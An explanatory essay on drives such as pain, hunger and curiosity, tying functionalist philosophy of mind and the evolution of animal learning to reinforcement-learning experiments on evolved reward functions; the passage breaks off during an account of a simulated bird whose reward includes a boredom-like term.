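# Pain, hunger, itch and curiosity as built-in drives for a learning agent

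## What is a drive, and what does functionalism say pain and hunger are?

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, thirst or pain, that makes some outcomes worth pursuing or avoiding and pushes an animal to act accordingly. The idea comes from psychology and physiology. Philosophers of mind have long used pain and hunger to test theories of what a mental state is, and computer scientists who build learning machines use a related concept, a number they call reward.

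A kitchen accident shows the parts of a drive such as pain. Someone grabs the handle of a pan on a hot stove, and their hand jerks back before they think. The hand hurts for the rest of the evening. The next day, they pick up a folded cloth before reaching for the pan.

The jerk is a fixed response, an inherited action triggered by a stimulus. It is much the same for a pan, a candle or an iron, and it does not prevent future burns. Using the cloth is learned behaviour, and using an oven glove or letting the pan cool would have worked as well. The pain is the drive, which is distinct from both the fixed response and the learned behaviour, and it makes a burnt hand an outcome worth avoiding. Avoiding burns is a built-in goal, since people do not have to learn to mind burns, though they do have to learn what prevents them. The drive serves a need, which is a bodily condition such as damaged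 skin in this case or low energy reserves in hunger.

Needs and drives can occur without each other. Kononova (2025) points out in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, that the body turns stored fat into energy and fights infections without the person doing anything. When fluid runs low, the body produces less saliva, which requires no action from the person, and also makes the person thirsty, which helps only if the person drinks. Drives also occur when no need requires action. A mosquito bite makes people want to scratch, for example, even though scratching usually makes it worse. Hunger is also different from wanting food, since people can want to eat just to pass the time, build muscle or avoid offending the cook.

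A rare medical condition suggests that the fixed response and the drive are separate too. Kononova cites two patients, whom Landrieu, Said and Allaire described in 1990, who pulled away from pinpricks and cried out normally but reported nothing unpleasant. One had broken several bones painlessly, so a working withdrawal reflex was evidently not enough to keep that patient safe. Two patients are weak evidence, though, and it is unclear from the description whether they felt pain at all.

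The border between reflexes and drives is also blurry in ordinary life. People can hold back a cough at a concert, even though coughing looks like a reflex, and they can briefly keep hold of a cup that is too hot.

### Functionalism

Functionalists think a state counts as pain because of what it does in the system it belongs to, whatever that system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes what a state does in terms of its causes, its effects and its interactions with other mental states, which together make up its functional role. Functionalists think pain is like the mousetrap in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap, whereas a diamond has to be carbon.

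Functionalists arrived at this view partly because two older views had problems. Identity theorists held that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, replied that they would then have to find one physical-chemical state that occurs in a mammal, a reptile and an octopus whenever the animal is in pain, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. He granted that evolution might have produced such a match, since octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately and are still strikingly alike. But the theory needs a match for every mental state, so it fails if, for example, octopuses and mammals can both be hungry but the physical state behind their hunger differs. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that someone could find such a case.

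Some behaviourists had held that to say Henry has a toothache is to say that he tends to moan and rub his jaw. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people with a strong enough motive can suppress every sign of pain, and good actors can produce the signs without it. What someone does about a pain depends on what else they believe and want. For example, a burn leads someone to use a cloth only if they think that cloth keeps out heat and they still want the soup.

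Putnam's own proposal was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. An animal that can feel pain has a certain kind of organisation, and it is in pain when its senses deliver inputs of a certain kind. He added a clause to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single sufferer: no part of the organism may have that organisation by itself. He admitted that all this was vague, but he did say what the organisation would probably have to include:

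- sensors that normally signal damage, or dangerous temperatures and pressures
- something like a preference function, a ranking of outcomes, on which those signals come very low
- some way of learning from experience.

A reflex needs the sensor and a muscle. The ranking and the learning are extra, and they are what lead to the cloth.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, took the description of a mental state's role from common sense, and he explained the method with a detective story. A detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each of them did and when, without saying who they are. The story defines the three names, so X is whoever did the things that X does in it. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to have done those things, it follows that they are X, Y and Z. For mental states, the story consists of everything that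 everybody knows about them, such as what people in a given state tend to do and that toothache is a kind of pain. The definitions can still work if a few of these platitudes are wrong.

Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, works the method through on a deliberately silly theory. Pinpricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Put a variable in place of each mental word and the definition comes out like this:

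*y* is in pain if and only if there are states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that pinpricks cause *x*₁, *x*₁ causes both *x*₂ and loud noises, *x*₂ causes brow-wrinkling, and *y* has *x*₁.

The right-hand side of the definition no longer contains any mental words. The definition still depends on a second mental state, the one previously called "worry", which is the main difference between it and the behaviourist's list of stimuli and responses.

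Putnam identifies pain with the functional state itself, while Lewis identifies it with whatever state occupies the functional role. That state is probably a neural state in humans and might be a different one in another species. The disagreement matters little for an account of drives, because on both views the role determines which state is pain.

A more realistic role for pain, put together from these authors and from Kononova, would run roughly as follows.

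- Typical causes: injury, or heat and pressure strong enough to injure.
- Effects on other states: the belief that something is wrong with the body, anxiety, and a desire for the pain to stop.
- Effects on behaviour: getting the hurt part away from whatever is hurting it, wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it, and sparing the part afterwards.
- Effects on learning: avoiding whatever led to the pain.

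Philosophers have written far less about hunger, so its list is less standard.

- Typical causes: low energy reserves, or a long time without food.
- Effects on other states: unpleasant sensations such as an empty stomach, weakness or light-headedness, an urge to eat even at a bad moment, and usually a desire for some food in particular.
- Effects on behaviour: looking for food, working for it and eating it.
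- Effects on learning: repeating whatever led to food.
- What ends it: eating enough.

The last item resembles a remark Putnam made about thirst. He wrote that nobody would count an animal as thirsty if its behaviour did not seem to aim at drinking and did not give way to satiation.

Apart from the wince and the moan, almost nothing on these lists is a particular movement. "Getting the hand away" and "finding food" are results that an agent can reach in many ways. Some philosophers and scientists argue from this that drives fix what matters to an agent but leave open what it does about it. On this view, the agent can cope with situations that neither its ancestors nor its designer foresaw, because it only needs to find new ways to reach goals it already has.

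Functionalism alone does not establish that pain or hunger has the open-ended role, since a functionalist could equally describe a state that triggers three reflexes and does nothing else. Whether hunger in a rat or pain in a fish has that role has to be settled by studying rats and fish. Block also objects that something could fill pain's whole role and still not be pain. Lewis, in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, held that a theory of what pain is already covers how it feels.

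### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The field has precise terms for distinguishing a goal from the means of reaching it, and the hot pan example can introduce most of them.

Suppose a kitchen robot starts out knowing nothing about pans. Its *state* is the situation it is in, either "empty gripper, hot pan" or "cloth in gripper, hot pan". Its *actions* are to grab the pan or take the cloth in the first state, and to lift the pan in the second. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens into a number. It gives −10 for a scorched gripper, +5 for a pan safely on the table and 0 for anything else. The robot's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing an action in each state, which here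 is to pick the action with the highest *value*. An action's value is the total future reward the robot predicts from taking it, and all values start at zero.

After each action the robot works out a *prediction error*:

prediction error = reward received + value of the best action now available − value predicted beforehand

It then corrects the old value by half the error. (Half is an arbitrary choice, and many versions also discount later rewards.) Suppose it happens to grab the pan on the first try.

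| Try | Action | Reward | Prediction error | New value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grab the pan | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | take the cloth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | lift the pan | +5 | +5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | take the cloth | 0 | +2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | lift the pan | +5 | +2.5 | 3.75 |

On the second try, the robot takes the cloth only because grabbing now looks worse. Taking the cloth earns no reward on the second or third try, but by the third try it has a positive value because it leads to a state from which the robot now expects reward. With more tries, both values rise towards 5.

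The reward function doesn't refer to cloths, so if an oven glove hangs where the cloth was, the policy has to change but the reward function doesn't. In this sense, a reward function resembles a built-in goal and a policy resembles learned behaviour. The resemblance is loose, and nothing in the example requires a reward of −10 to hurt.

In an animal laboratory, "reward" often means an object, such as a food pellet, while in reinforcement learning it means a number. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the two should be kept apart. Behaviourists claimed to explain what rats learned without mentioning inner states, yet they usually kept their rats well below normal body weight, and so could assume that the rats were hungry and wanted the food. The same pellet may be worth a great deal to a starved rat and almost nothing to a full one, so a reward function that describes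 this must depend on the rat's condition as well as on the pellet.

*Reinforcement Learning* also proposes the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, over time. An animal that is thirsty, tired and in pain at once may or may not add these up on a single scale.

### Which states are bodily drives?

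Pain, itch, hunger, thirst, breathlessness and fatigue are usually grouped together. Kononova adds nausea, the urges to urinate and defecate, and feelings of heat and cold, and calls the whole group homeostatic drives. Homeostasis is the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature, fluid and oxygen within the range it needs to live. On her account, people feel these drives as sensations in the body, usually find them pleasant or unpleasant (philosophers call this their valence), and feel an urge to do something about the body. Her drives are felt experiences, a narrower category than internal states. Heartbeats don't qualify, because although a racing heart may frighten someone into sitting down, the urge to sit comes from the fear.

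Some support for the grouping is anatomical. Signals for pain, itch, temperature and muscle ache travel up the same pathway in the spinal cord and end in the insular cortex, a region that also receives signals from the internal organs. Signals for fine touch take another route. This is decent evidence that a single system monitors the body. But heartbeat sensations engage the same region without being drives, so the urge must be what makes something a drive.

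The philosopher David Armstrong classed itches and pains as sensations with a place in the body, together with a reaction to them, but hunger and thirst as simply desires for food and drink. Kononova answers that hunger is often located in the stomach, and that people can desire food without being hungry. The second point seems stronger. Not all neuroscientists rely on the concept of a drive. Kent Berridge's review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) treats drive reduction, the core of the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of learning, as one concept of motivation among many.

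Curiosity is harder to classify than pain, hunger or itch. Kononova's list omits it, although she leaves the list open to any experience with the right function and feel. Curiosity has no obvious location in the body, and no obvious bodily quantity runs low when a person learns nothing new. Yet its role seems similar to hunger's. A toddler with a closed box wants to know what is inside without being taught to want it, and she may shake the box, bite it or bring it to an adult to find out. Curiosity is a drive if a drive is any internal state that makes outcomes worth pursuing, but not if a drive must also involve a bodily need.

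## Why would evolution build in goals instead of responses?

Chickens peck at small grains without learning to. This fixed response keeps them fed as long as their food comes as small grains. They could instead have inherited only a liking for grain when hungry, and had to learn where to find it and how to get at it. That seems worse for a chick, which would waste time learning and might starve first, but people get most of their food this way, since nobody is born knowing how to buy or peel an orange.

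The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has argued for decades that inherited goals are usually a better design than inherited responses. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, such as a sweet taste, and a punisher as anything it will escape from or avoid. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reward is a number. An animal works for something if it can take arbitrary actions to get it. If a rat can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for food, the sight of food is not tied by inheritance to one movement. *Euglena*, a single-celled organism, moves towards light as a fixed response, so Rolls would not call light a reward for it.

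Rolls's argument starts from how much the genes have to specify. Suppose an animal eats 20 kinds of sweet fruit, and each kind can turn up in 10 sorts of places that call for different movements. Fixed responses would take 200 inherited rules, each linking a sight or smell to a movement. If the animal can learn, a single inherited reward, the taste of sweetness when it is hungry, covers all 200 cases. It also covers a new fruit, or a familiar fruit in a new place, where the animal has no inherited rule. Rolls estimates that genes specify about 100 such unlearned rewards and punishers, including a salty taste for an animal short of salt, a pleasant touch, and pain.

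The learning then happens in two stages. The animal first learns which sights and sounds go with a reward, for example that a certain red fruit tastes sweet. This can take only one trial. It then learns which actions get the fruit, which is usually slower because it involves trial and error. But an animal that already pulls down branches to eat the leaves can try the same action to get fruit, and Rolls thinks reusing old actions for new rewards can make the second stage much faster.

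Genes don't even need to specify a reward for every nutrient. An animal short of a vitamin may at first show no preference for a food that contains it. When its condition improves some time after eating the food, the animal learns to associate the taste with the improvement and chooses that food in future. A general sensitivity to its own condition can therefore replace many inherited tastes.

Building in goals also requires genetic information for a brain that can learn, though every reward uses the same learning machinery, so the amount needed per reward falls as the number of rewards grows. The rewards must also have the right strengths relative to each other. An animal that is very short of water and slightly short of food should look for water, and Rolls accepts that evolution must calibrate each reward carefully for animals to make such choices well. A fixed response to a single stimulus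 needs less calibration. His claim that goals take less genetic information to specify than responses therefore seems plausible for animals that live in varied surroundings and do many different things, and weaker for animals that do only a few.

Richard Dawkins gave a short version of this idea in *The Selfish Gene*, his 1976 book on evolution, so Rolls seems ungenerous when he writes that the book did not feature it. Dawkins imagined genes supplying an animal with a list of things defined as pleasant, such as a sweet taste, and a list defined as nasty, such as pain and nausea. The animal would repeat whatever brings something pleasant and stop doing whatever brings something nasty. Dawkins saw the same two advantages as Rolls: the genes need fewer detailed rules, and the animal can cope with changes that were not predictable in detail. Rolls develops the idea much further, with an account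 of the learning and of the brain regions involved.

He also describes a way to test whether an animal is acting for a goal. Experimenters train it to do something for a food, then let it eat that food elsewhere until it has had enough. If the goal controls the action, the animal won't perform it at the next opportunity, and early in training it doesn't. After a lot of practice, though, the animal often carries on anyway, because the action has become a habit triggered by the sight of the food or lever. Learned behaviour can therefore become nearly as rigid as inherited behaviour, at least until the habit fades.

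### When does learning pay?

The case for built-in goals depends on how likely the world is to change. Suppose an animal faces a situation 100 times in its life and scores a point each time it does the right thing. An animal with a fixed response scores 100 if the world is as it was when the response evolved, and 0 if the world has changed. An animal with a goal has to learn the right action. If it gets it wrong 10 times first, it scores 90 in either case. Learning therefore scores higher on average when the chance that the world has changed is above 10%.

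If *p* is the probability that the world has not changed, the fixed response scores 100*p* on average. Learning wins when

100*p* < 90, which means *p* < 0.9.

So learning is better if the chance of change is above one in ten. More generally, if an animal meets the situation *n* times and needs *m* mistakes to learn the right response, learning is better when the chance of change is above *m*/*n*. An animal that lives long enough to face the situation only 20 times, and needs 10 mistakes, should learn only if the chance of change is above one half. Other things being equal, fixed responses are therefore more likely to be better for animals with short lives.

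The example leaves out several costs of learning:

- Mistakes can kill. If each of the 10 mistakes carries a 5% risk of death and they all come first, the learner survives them only about 60% of the time. Its average score falls to about 54, and the break-even point falls to about 0.54.
- Learning may be slow. A learner that needs 60 tries scores 40, so it does better only if the world has probably changed.
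- Brains and memories use energy and materials. Fruit flies that experimenters selected to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age more slowly, turned out to be worse learners, which suggests that learning trades off against other things a fly's body needs.

It also leaves out the risk of extinction, which favours learning. At *p* = 0.95 the fixed response averages 95 and beats the learner. But if a change hits every member of a lineage at once and none of them can learn, they all score zero and the lineage dies out. With a 5% chance of that in each generation, the lineage has only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 generations, despite its higher average.

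Another, less obvious assumption is that experience teaches the right lesson. Suppose a fly is choosing between two foods to lay her eggs on. What she learns about them today may not predict which will be better for her offspring. Let *r* be the probability that it does, and suppose she scores nothing after her 10 mistakes if it doesn't. The learner now averages 90*r*, so learning is better only when 100*p* is below 90*r*.

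| Chance that the inherited choice is still right (*p*) | Chance that experience is right (*r*) | Fixed response | Learner | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 95 | 90 | fixed response |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 95 | 45 | fixed response |
| 0.6 | 1 | 60 | 90 | learner |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 45 | fixed response |

Evolution favors learning only when the world changes and experience is a good guide to it. This explains why change can select both for and against learning, a puzzle described in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016). If the better food changes between generations but stays the same during a fly's life, an inherited preference goes out of date while a learned one stays useful. If the better food changes from hour to hour, what the fly learned in the morning doesn't help it in the afternoon.

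Researchers have found this hard to test by comparing species, because such comparisons rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*). Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, instead controlled the evolution of fruit flies, which breed fast enough for an experimenter to watch many generations.

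The experiment varied how fixed the best action was (*p*) and how reliable a fly's experience was (*r*) across populations of flies. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, reports that the populations evolved under these conditions for 30 generations. Whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on the combination of the two variables, as in the table, where neither column alone determines which does better. This is good evidence for the theory because the experimenters set the amount and kind of change themselves and did not have to guess at it.

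The result concerns when learning is advantageous, not where goals come from. The flies already had likes and dislikes, and the experiment did not compare flies that had built-in goals with flies that didn't. Rolls's argument also depends on the claim that a learner must have something to learn from.

Other fly experiments show that the choice between learning and instinct is less simple. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept populations for 51 generations in conditions meant to favour learning by association, and ended up with better learners. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, then tested what happens when the same egg-laying site is the better choice in every generation. The flies evolved better learning there as well, though on the simple theory a fixed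 preference should have taken over. One possible reason is that an inherited preference takes many generations to become strong, and until then a fly that learns quickly will make the right choice more often. If so, the break-even example is a better description of where evolution might eventually settle than of how it gets there.

Evolution can also affect what an animal learns easily. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) bred flies for 40 generations in populations where either smell or colour was the reliable cue. Flies from the smell populations then learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from the colour populations did the opposite. The flies still had to learn which smell or colour mattered, but they had inherited a readiness to learn from the kind of cue that had been reliable. An animal that attends to the right cue needs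 fewer mistakes to learn.

### Slow selection and fast learning

In the break-even example, the learner somehow recognises its 10 mistakes as mistakes. In evolutionary terms, a mistake is something that lowers fitness, the animal's success in surviving and reproducing. But an animal can't learn from fitness directly, because it can't try again after dying and may never find out how many grandchildren it had.

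In reinforcement learning, working out which decisions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, illustrates it with a business. Suppose a company's owner learns nothing about how it is doing except, at the end, whether it went bankrupt. Over the years, the owner and staff have made perhaps billions of decisions, including whom to hire, which shops to rent and what advertisements to place. After a bankruptcy, the owner would know that something went wrong, but the cause could have been the accountant, the location, a war abroad or a bit of everything.

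Selection can get around the problem by brute force. Among many companies that do things differently, good decisions will on average be more common in the survivors than in the bankrupt ones, even if nobody knows why. This is slow and wasteful, but survival is the real test, and a company can't survive by being good at something that doesn't matter.

Gwern suggests that many systems combine two levels of feedback. At the outer level, death, bankruptcy or failure to reproduce gives slow feedback about what ultimately counts. At the inner level, a learner gets quick feedback from some other signal, and the outer level determines over time which of these signals survive. The inner signal lets the learner improve much faster, but it can be wrong.

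An animal that makes 100 choices a day for 10 years makes 365,000 choices, but it has only a handful of reproductive outcomes to judge them by. A sweet taste gives it feedback within seconds of a bite. Animals that found the wrong things sweet, or didn't mind burns, left fewer descendants, so those traits are now rare. In the terms of the kitchen robot, selection shapes the reward function over many generations, and the animal learns its policy within one lifetime. Computer scientists have simulated this arrangement, and Gwern uses it to explain why pain hurts.

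Gwern acknowledges that evolution works less well on companies than on animals. Evolution needs things that vary, face selection and copy themselves. Animals copy their genes accurately enough for a useful reward to spread and stay, but companies do not copy themselves well. When a good company sets up a new division, the division may have none of the qualities that made the parent good. So improvements get lost, and Gwern doubts that, new technology aside, the average company is much more efficient than one of 50 years ago.

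The two-level picture gives a good reason why a learner needs built-in goals that are easier to detect than fitness. It doesn't show that a learner does better than a fixed response, because the same slow selection can produce reflexes. Drives can also go wrong in this picture, since an animal pursues a sweet taste whether or not the food contains sugar.

### Where fixed responses hold their own

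Many organisms manage without much learning. Staddon says in *Adaptive Behavior and Learning* that stimulus–response mechanisms, with some sensitivity to rates of change, are enough in a wide range of cases. An animal with these mechanisms only has to approach good things and avoid bad ones, which it distinguishes by innately coded signals. If the good things reliably lie in the direction of more light or more sugar, the animal has little to learn.

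Reflexes also work better when there is no time to compare options. Someone who stopped to weigh them while touching a hot pan would be burned. According to Rolls, the brain has several routes from a stimulus to an action, which evolution added one after another without removing the earlier ones. Reflexes such as pulling back a limb run through the spinal cord and brainstem, while actions chosen for a goal depend on parts of the cortex. He claims that specifying goals is the better way to organise most behaviour, with a few fixed responses for cases where they work well.

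The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and the neuroscientist Barbara Finlay argue in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors* (2018) that even so-called reflexes are flexible actions that depend on the situation. Their main example is the zebrafish larva, which is about 5 millimetres long and has almost no experience. When something looms at it, it can bend into a C shape and flip away in under 24 milliseconds. This looks like a textbook reflex, and large neurons in the brainstem drive it.

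But the flip is only the fastest of the larva's escapes. When the larva has about 50 milliseconds more, those neurons gradually drop out of the process and the direction of escape becomes more random. With up to 200 milliseconds, it can take account of places to hide, and the processing spreads through its brain. This variety is useful because predators can learn or evolve to anticipate an escape that is always the same.

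Barrett and Finlay think laboratory experiments make defensive behaviour look more rigid than it is. A rat alone in a bare box has nowhere to hide, no other rats to warn it, and no useful way to respond to a loud noise or a shock, so it isn't surprising if it does the same thing every time. The researchers also draw on work on how brains control movement. An animal can run between two places along many paths, with many combinations of joint movements for each path and many combinations of muscles for each joint movement. A stored sequence of muscle contractions would often fail, so the brain has to put together movements that suit the ground and the state of the body.

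If they are right, Rolls's contrast between rewards and rigid responses is too sharp. Inherited behaviour can be much more adaptable than a chicken's pecking, which makes it a stronger alternative to built-in goals than he allows. This seems to be their stronger objection to Rolls, because the larva's flexibility depends so little on experience.

Still, adjusting an action to the situation is different from learning a new one. A larva that flips, swerves or hides depending on how much time it has may be choosing among options its ancestors also had. The example doesn't show it discovering a new way to escape from a predator unlike any its ancestors met, which is the kind of plasticity Rolls credits to built-in goals. Barrett and Finlay's argument is also partly an extrapolation. They reason that if defensive actions are like other purposeful movements, brains assemble them flexibly too. But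 they accept that intentions may not fully govern the most basic reflexes, such as startle, and that an animal that has to act at once may have to move without correcting its errors. So there is still a case for fast, relatively fixed responses in emergencies, even if few responses are as fixed as the word "reflex" implies.

A built-in goal is useless to an animal that can't find a way to achieve it. A liking for sweetness would not help *Euglena* unless it could also try different movements and keep the ones that worked. Even a good learner can fail if the first reward is too hard to reach. A newborn mammal that had to discover feeding by trying random movements would probably starve before it got any milk.

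Inherited responses often get the learner started. Newborn mammals suck without learning how, and the milk is a reward they can learn from. Later, they can use actions learned for one reward to get others, and inherited tendencies to notice the right cues narrow the search for what works.

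## Do simulated creatures with evolved rewards outdo those with fixed behaviour?

Programmers can use simulated creatures to test whether built-in goals help, since nobody can rerun the evolution of mammals without them. They define fitness, let some creatures learn while others keep the same behaviour for life, and see which do better. Creatures with evolved rewards have done well in most of these experiments, though several compare them only with other learners.

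### Learning from an inherited evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1992) asked in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* whether creatures could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Each learner had two neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs through many adjustable connections. The action network determined what the creature did. The evaluation network scored the results, and its scores trained the action network. Batali and Grundy explain in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996) that both networks evolved.

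If a creature's evaluation network gives low energy a bad score, the creature learns to repeat whatever restores its energy, so the score works rather like hunger. A creature whose network gave low energy a good score would learn to starve itself and would probably leave no descendants to inherit the network.

Ackley and Littman compared creatures that both learned and evolved with creatures that did only one of these, or neither. Populations that did both survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that did only one. A creature that evolves but can't learn behaves the same way all its life. If creatures learn but don't evolve, there is no selection to correct a bad evaluation network, and a creature learns from a bad one as readily as from a good one.

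This result directly favours evolved goals over fixed behaviour, but there are two reasons for caution. The winning creatures inherited their starting actions as well as their evaluations, so we can't credit the goals alone. Useful evaluations were also easy to evolve. Batali and Grundy point out that the evaluation networks' inputs included the creature's health and energy, which determined which creatures died and which reproduced. The networks needed to evolve little more than a preference for high values, whereas a real animal has to rely on clues such as a sweet taste.

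Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It flourished for a long time before it died out. They connect its long success with the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. Suppose a built-in goal leads some creatures to learn to approach plants, which are good to eat. They survive better than creatures that don't learn this. Any descendants born with a slight tendency to approach plants have less to learn and do better still. Learning keeps the lineage alive and determines which inherited tendencies are useful. After many generations, the creatures approach plants from birth, so the built-in goal has led to a fixed response, although nothing a parent learned entered its genes.

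They connect the extinction with shielding, which happens when one part of a creature makes up for a fault in another, so that selection no longer removes the fault. In a creature with two networks, good inborn actions could shield a bad evaluation. If the creatures approach plants from birth, a mutation that makes the evaluation network score plants badly does little harm at first, and such mutations can accumulate. The creatures would then have goals that no longer fit their world, and would do badly as soon as they had to learn something new.

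Batali and Grundy asked whether evaluations could evolve when no input shows so plainly how well the agent is doing. They also argue that at least one evaluation must be inborn. If an animal learned what counts as good, another evaluation would have to guide that learning, and if that one were also learned, it would need another, and so on.

Their worlds have only 16 states and four actions, with no food or predators. In one of them, a state is a row of four digits, each 0 or 1, and each action flips one digit. A row with exactly two 1s adds a point of fitness, a row with three or four 1s subtracts a point, and any other row has no effect. An agent at 0111 should flip one of the 1s, but nothing in its input marks the new row as better, so it must have inherited an evaluation that happens to favour rows with two 1s.

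In some of these worlds, populations of learners outperformed populations with innate behaviour, and the learners' own innate behaviour improved over the generations, as Baldwin would have expected. In others this didn't happen, depending on the details of both the world and the agents. Where evaluations evolved, they were fairly accurate, but they had systematic distortions that often made the agents behave better. So even here, the best goal to build in was not always an accurate measure of fitness.

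### Searching for the best reward

A more exact way to ask which goals are worth building in comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They take a learner, a range of environments it might be born into, a measure of fitness, and a set of candidate reward functions. To test a candidate, they give it to a newborn learner, let the learner live out its life in one of the environments, and add up the fitness it achieves. They repeat this in many environments and take the average. If *h* is the history of one such life and *F*(*h*) its fitness, then

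optimal reward function = the candidate with the highest average *F*(*h*).

As in Gwern's two-level picture, the learner never observes *F* and learns only from its reward. Ackley and Littman's set-up is slightly different. Singh and colleagues regard its evaluation network as closer to inherited value than to inherited reward.

The most obvious candidate for a reward function is fitness itself. Because the set of candidates includes it, the optimal reward function can't do worse, so the experiments are interesting only if another candidate does better.

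The first experiment takes place on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. There is food in one corner and water in another. Their positions stay fixed for a learner's life of 75,000 steps, but change from one learner to the next. Eating relieves the learner's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds a point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty learner can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

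Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the fittest learners:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, relieving thirst is worth 0.04 a step. Singh and colleagues disregard the difference in the bottom row, which oddly seems to favour thirst, because that row applies only when the learner is not hungry, which is rare.

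A reward for fitness alone is the same whether or not the learner is thirsty. Many reward functions beat the best fitness-only reward, and all of them penalised a hungry learner for being thirsty. Singh and colleagues plot the margin without giving a number, but they found it highly statistically significant (*p* < 0.00001).

The thirst penalty works because the learner's reward improves as soon as it drinks. Without the penalty, only eating brings reward, so credit for a drink has to pass back from the meal through every step of the walk between the two corners, as credit for taking the cloth did with the kitchen robot.

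The penalty also has to be about the right size. A penalty of 0.04 a step for ten steps makes a drink worth roughly 0.4, less than the 0.5 or 1.0 for a meal. With some of the other reward functions, the learner was free of thirst for much more of its life but ate too seldom. Performance peaked at 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties worked better than rewarding fitness alone. This supports Rolls's admission that evolution must calibrate rewards carefully.

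The table doesn't include the water's location, so each learner had to find it, and ended up walking back and forth between the food and water in its own grid. The reward function reflects the fact that thirst gets in the way of eating, which is true in every life. The learned policy adds what is true only in that learner's life, such as where the water is.

A reward function that gave a positive number for eating and zero for everything else did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because it had no negative numbers. The learner's values all start near zero, so if it receives a small negative reward at each step while hungry, the actions it has tried soon have lower values than those it hasn't, and it tries something new. Mildly unpleasant hunger therefore makes the learner explore even before it has found any food.

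The search went through a list of reward functions, which is not much like evolution. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used a program that breeds and mutates other programs to look for reward functions on the same grid. It found better ones than the list contained, partly because it wasn't restricted to preset numbers. Adding up to four irrelevant random variables slowed its progress relatively little. Random variation and selection can evidently find a useful thirst penalty, at least in a world this small.

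### Rewarding a step on the way

In the second experiment, the food is in two boxes, again in corners that vary from life to life. The learner has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, while the box is half open, because the food escapes after that step. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Opening a box adds no fitness.

In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no learner could gain fitness in that time, whatever its reward. The best of the 54,000 reward functions in the search still encouraged a hungry learner to open boxes, by reducing the penalty for hunger from 0.05 a step to 0.01 when a box was half open. A learner with this reward spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and it was ready when the food arrived. A learner with the best fitness-based reward began to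 learn that boxes were worth opening only after the food arrived.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe another difference in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Learners with the best reward ran between the two boxes and ate from both, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Moving between the boxes gets more food because the trip takes fewer than ten steps on average, and an open box takes about ten to close. As with thirst, a reward could push this behaviour too far. Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but left the learner too little time to eat.

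The experiment with empty boxes is artificial, since the experimenters guaranteed that an apparently useless skill would become useful later. But the best reward function also favoured half-open boxes when food was there from the start, and in that version the reward for them was positive. So the advantage doesn't depend on an early period without food.

### Why a perfect learner would not need drives

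A learner can get more of one thing when it is rewarded for another. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) explains this by the learner's limits. The paper is about a designer who wants an artificial agent to achieve something, but evolution can take the designer's place.

Their agent is a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see the worm, but it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and reaching a worm can take up to eight. Suppose it plans three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away. If only worms bring reward, none of the moves it considers earns any, so it moves at random.

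Sorg and colleagues added a second reward, for actions the bird had not taken recently. If the bird last took an action in a given place *c* steps ago, the feature behind this reward is 1 − 1/*c*, which is 0 for an action it took on the previous step and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. The reward acts like boredom and leads the bird to search the corridors more systematically.

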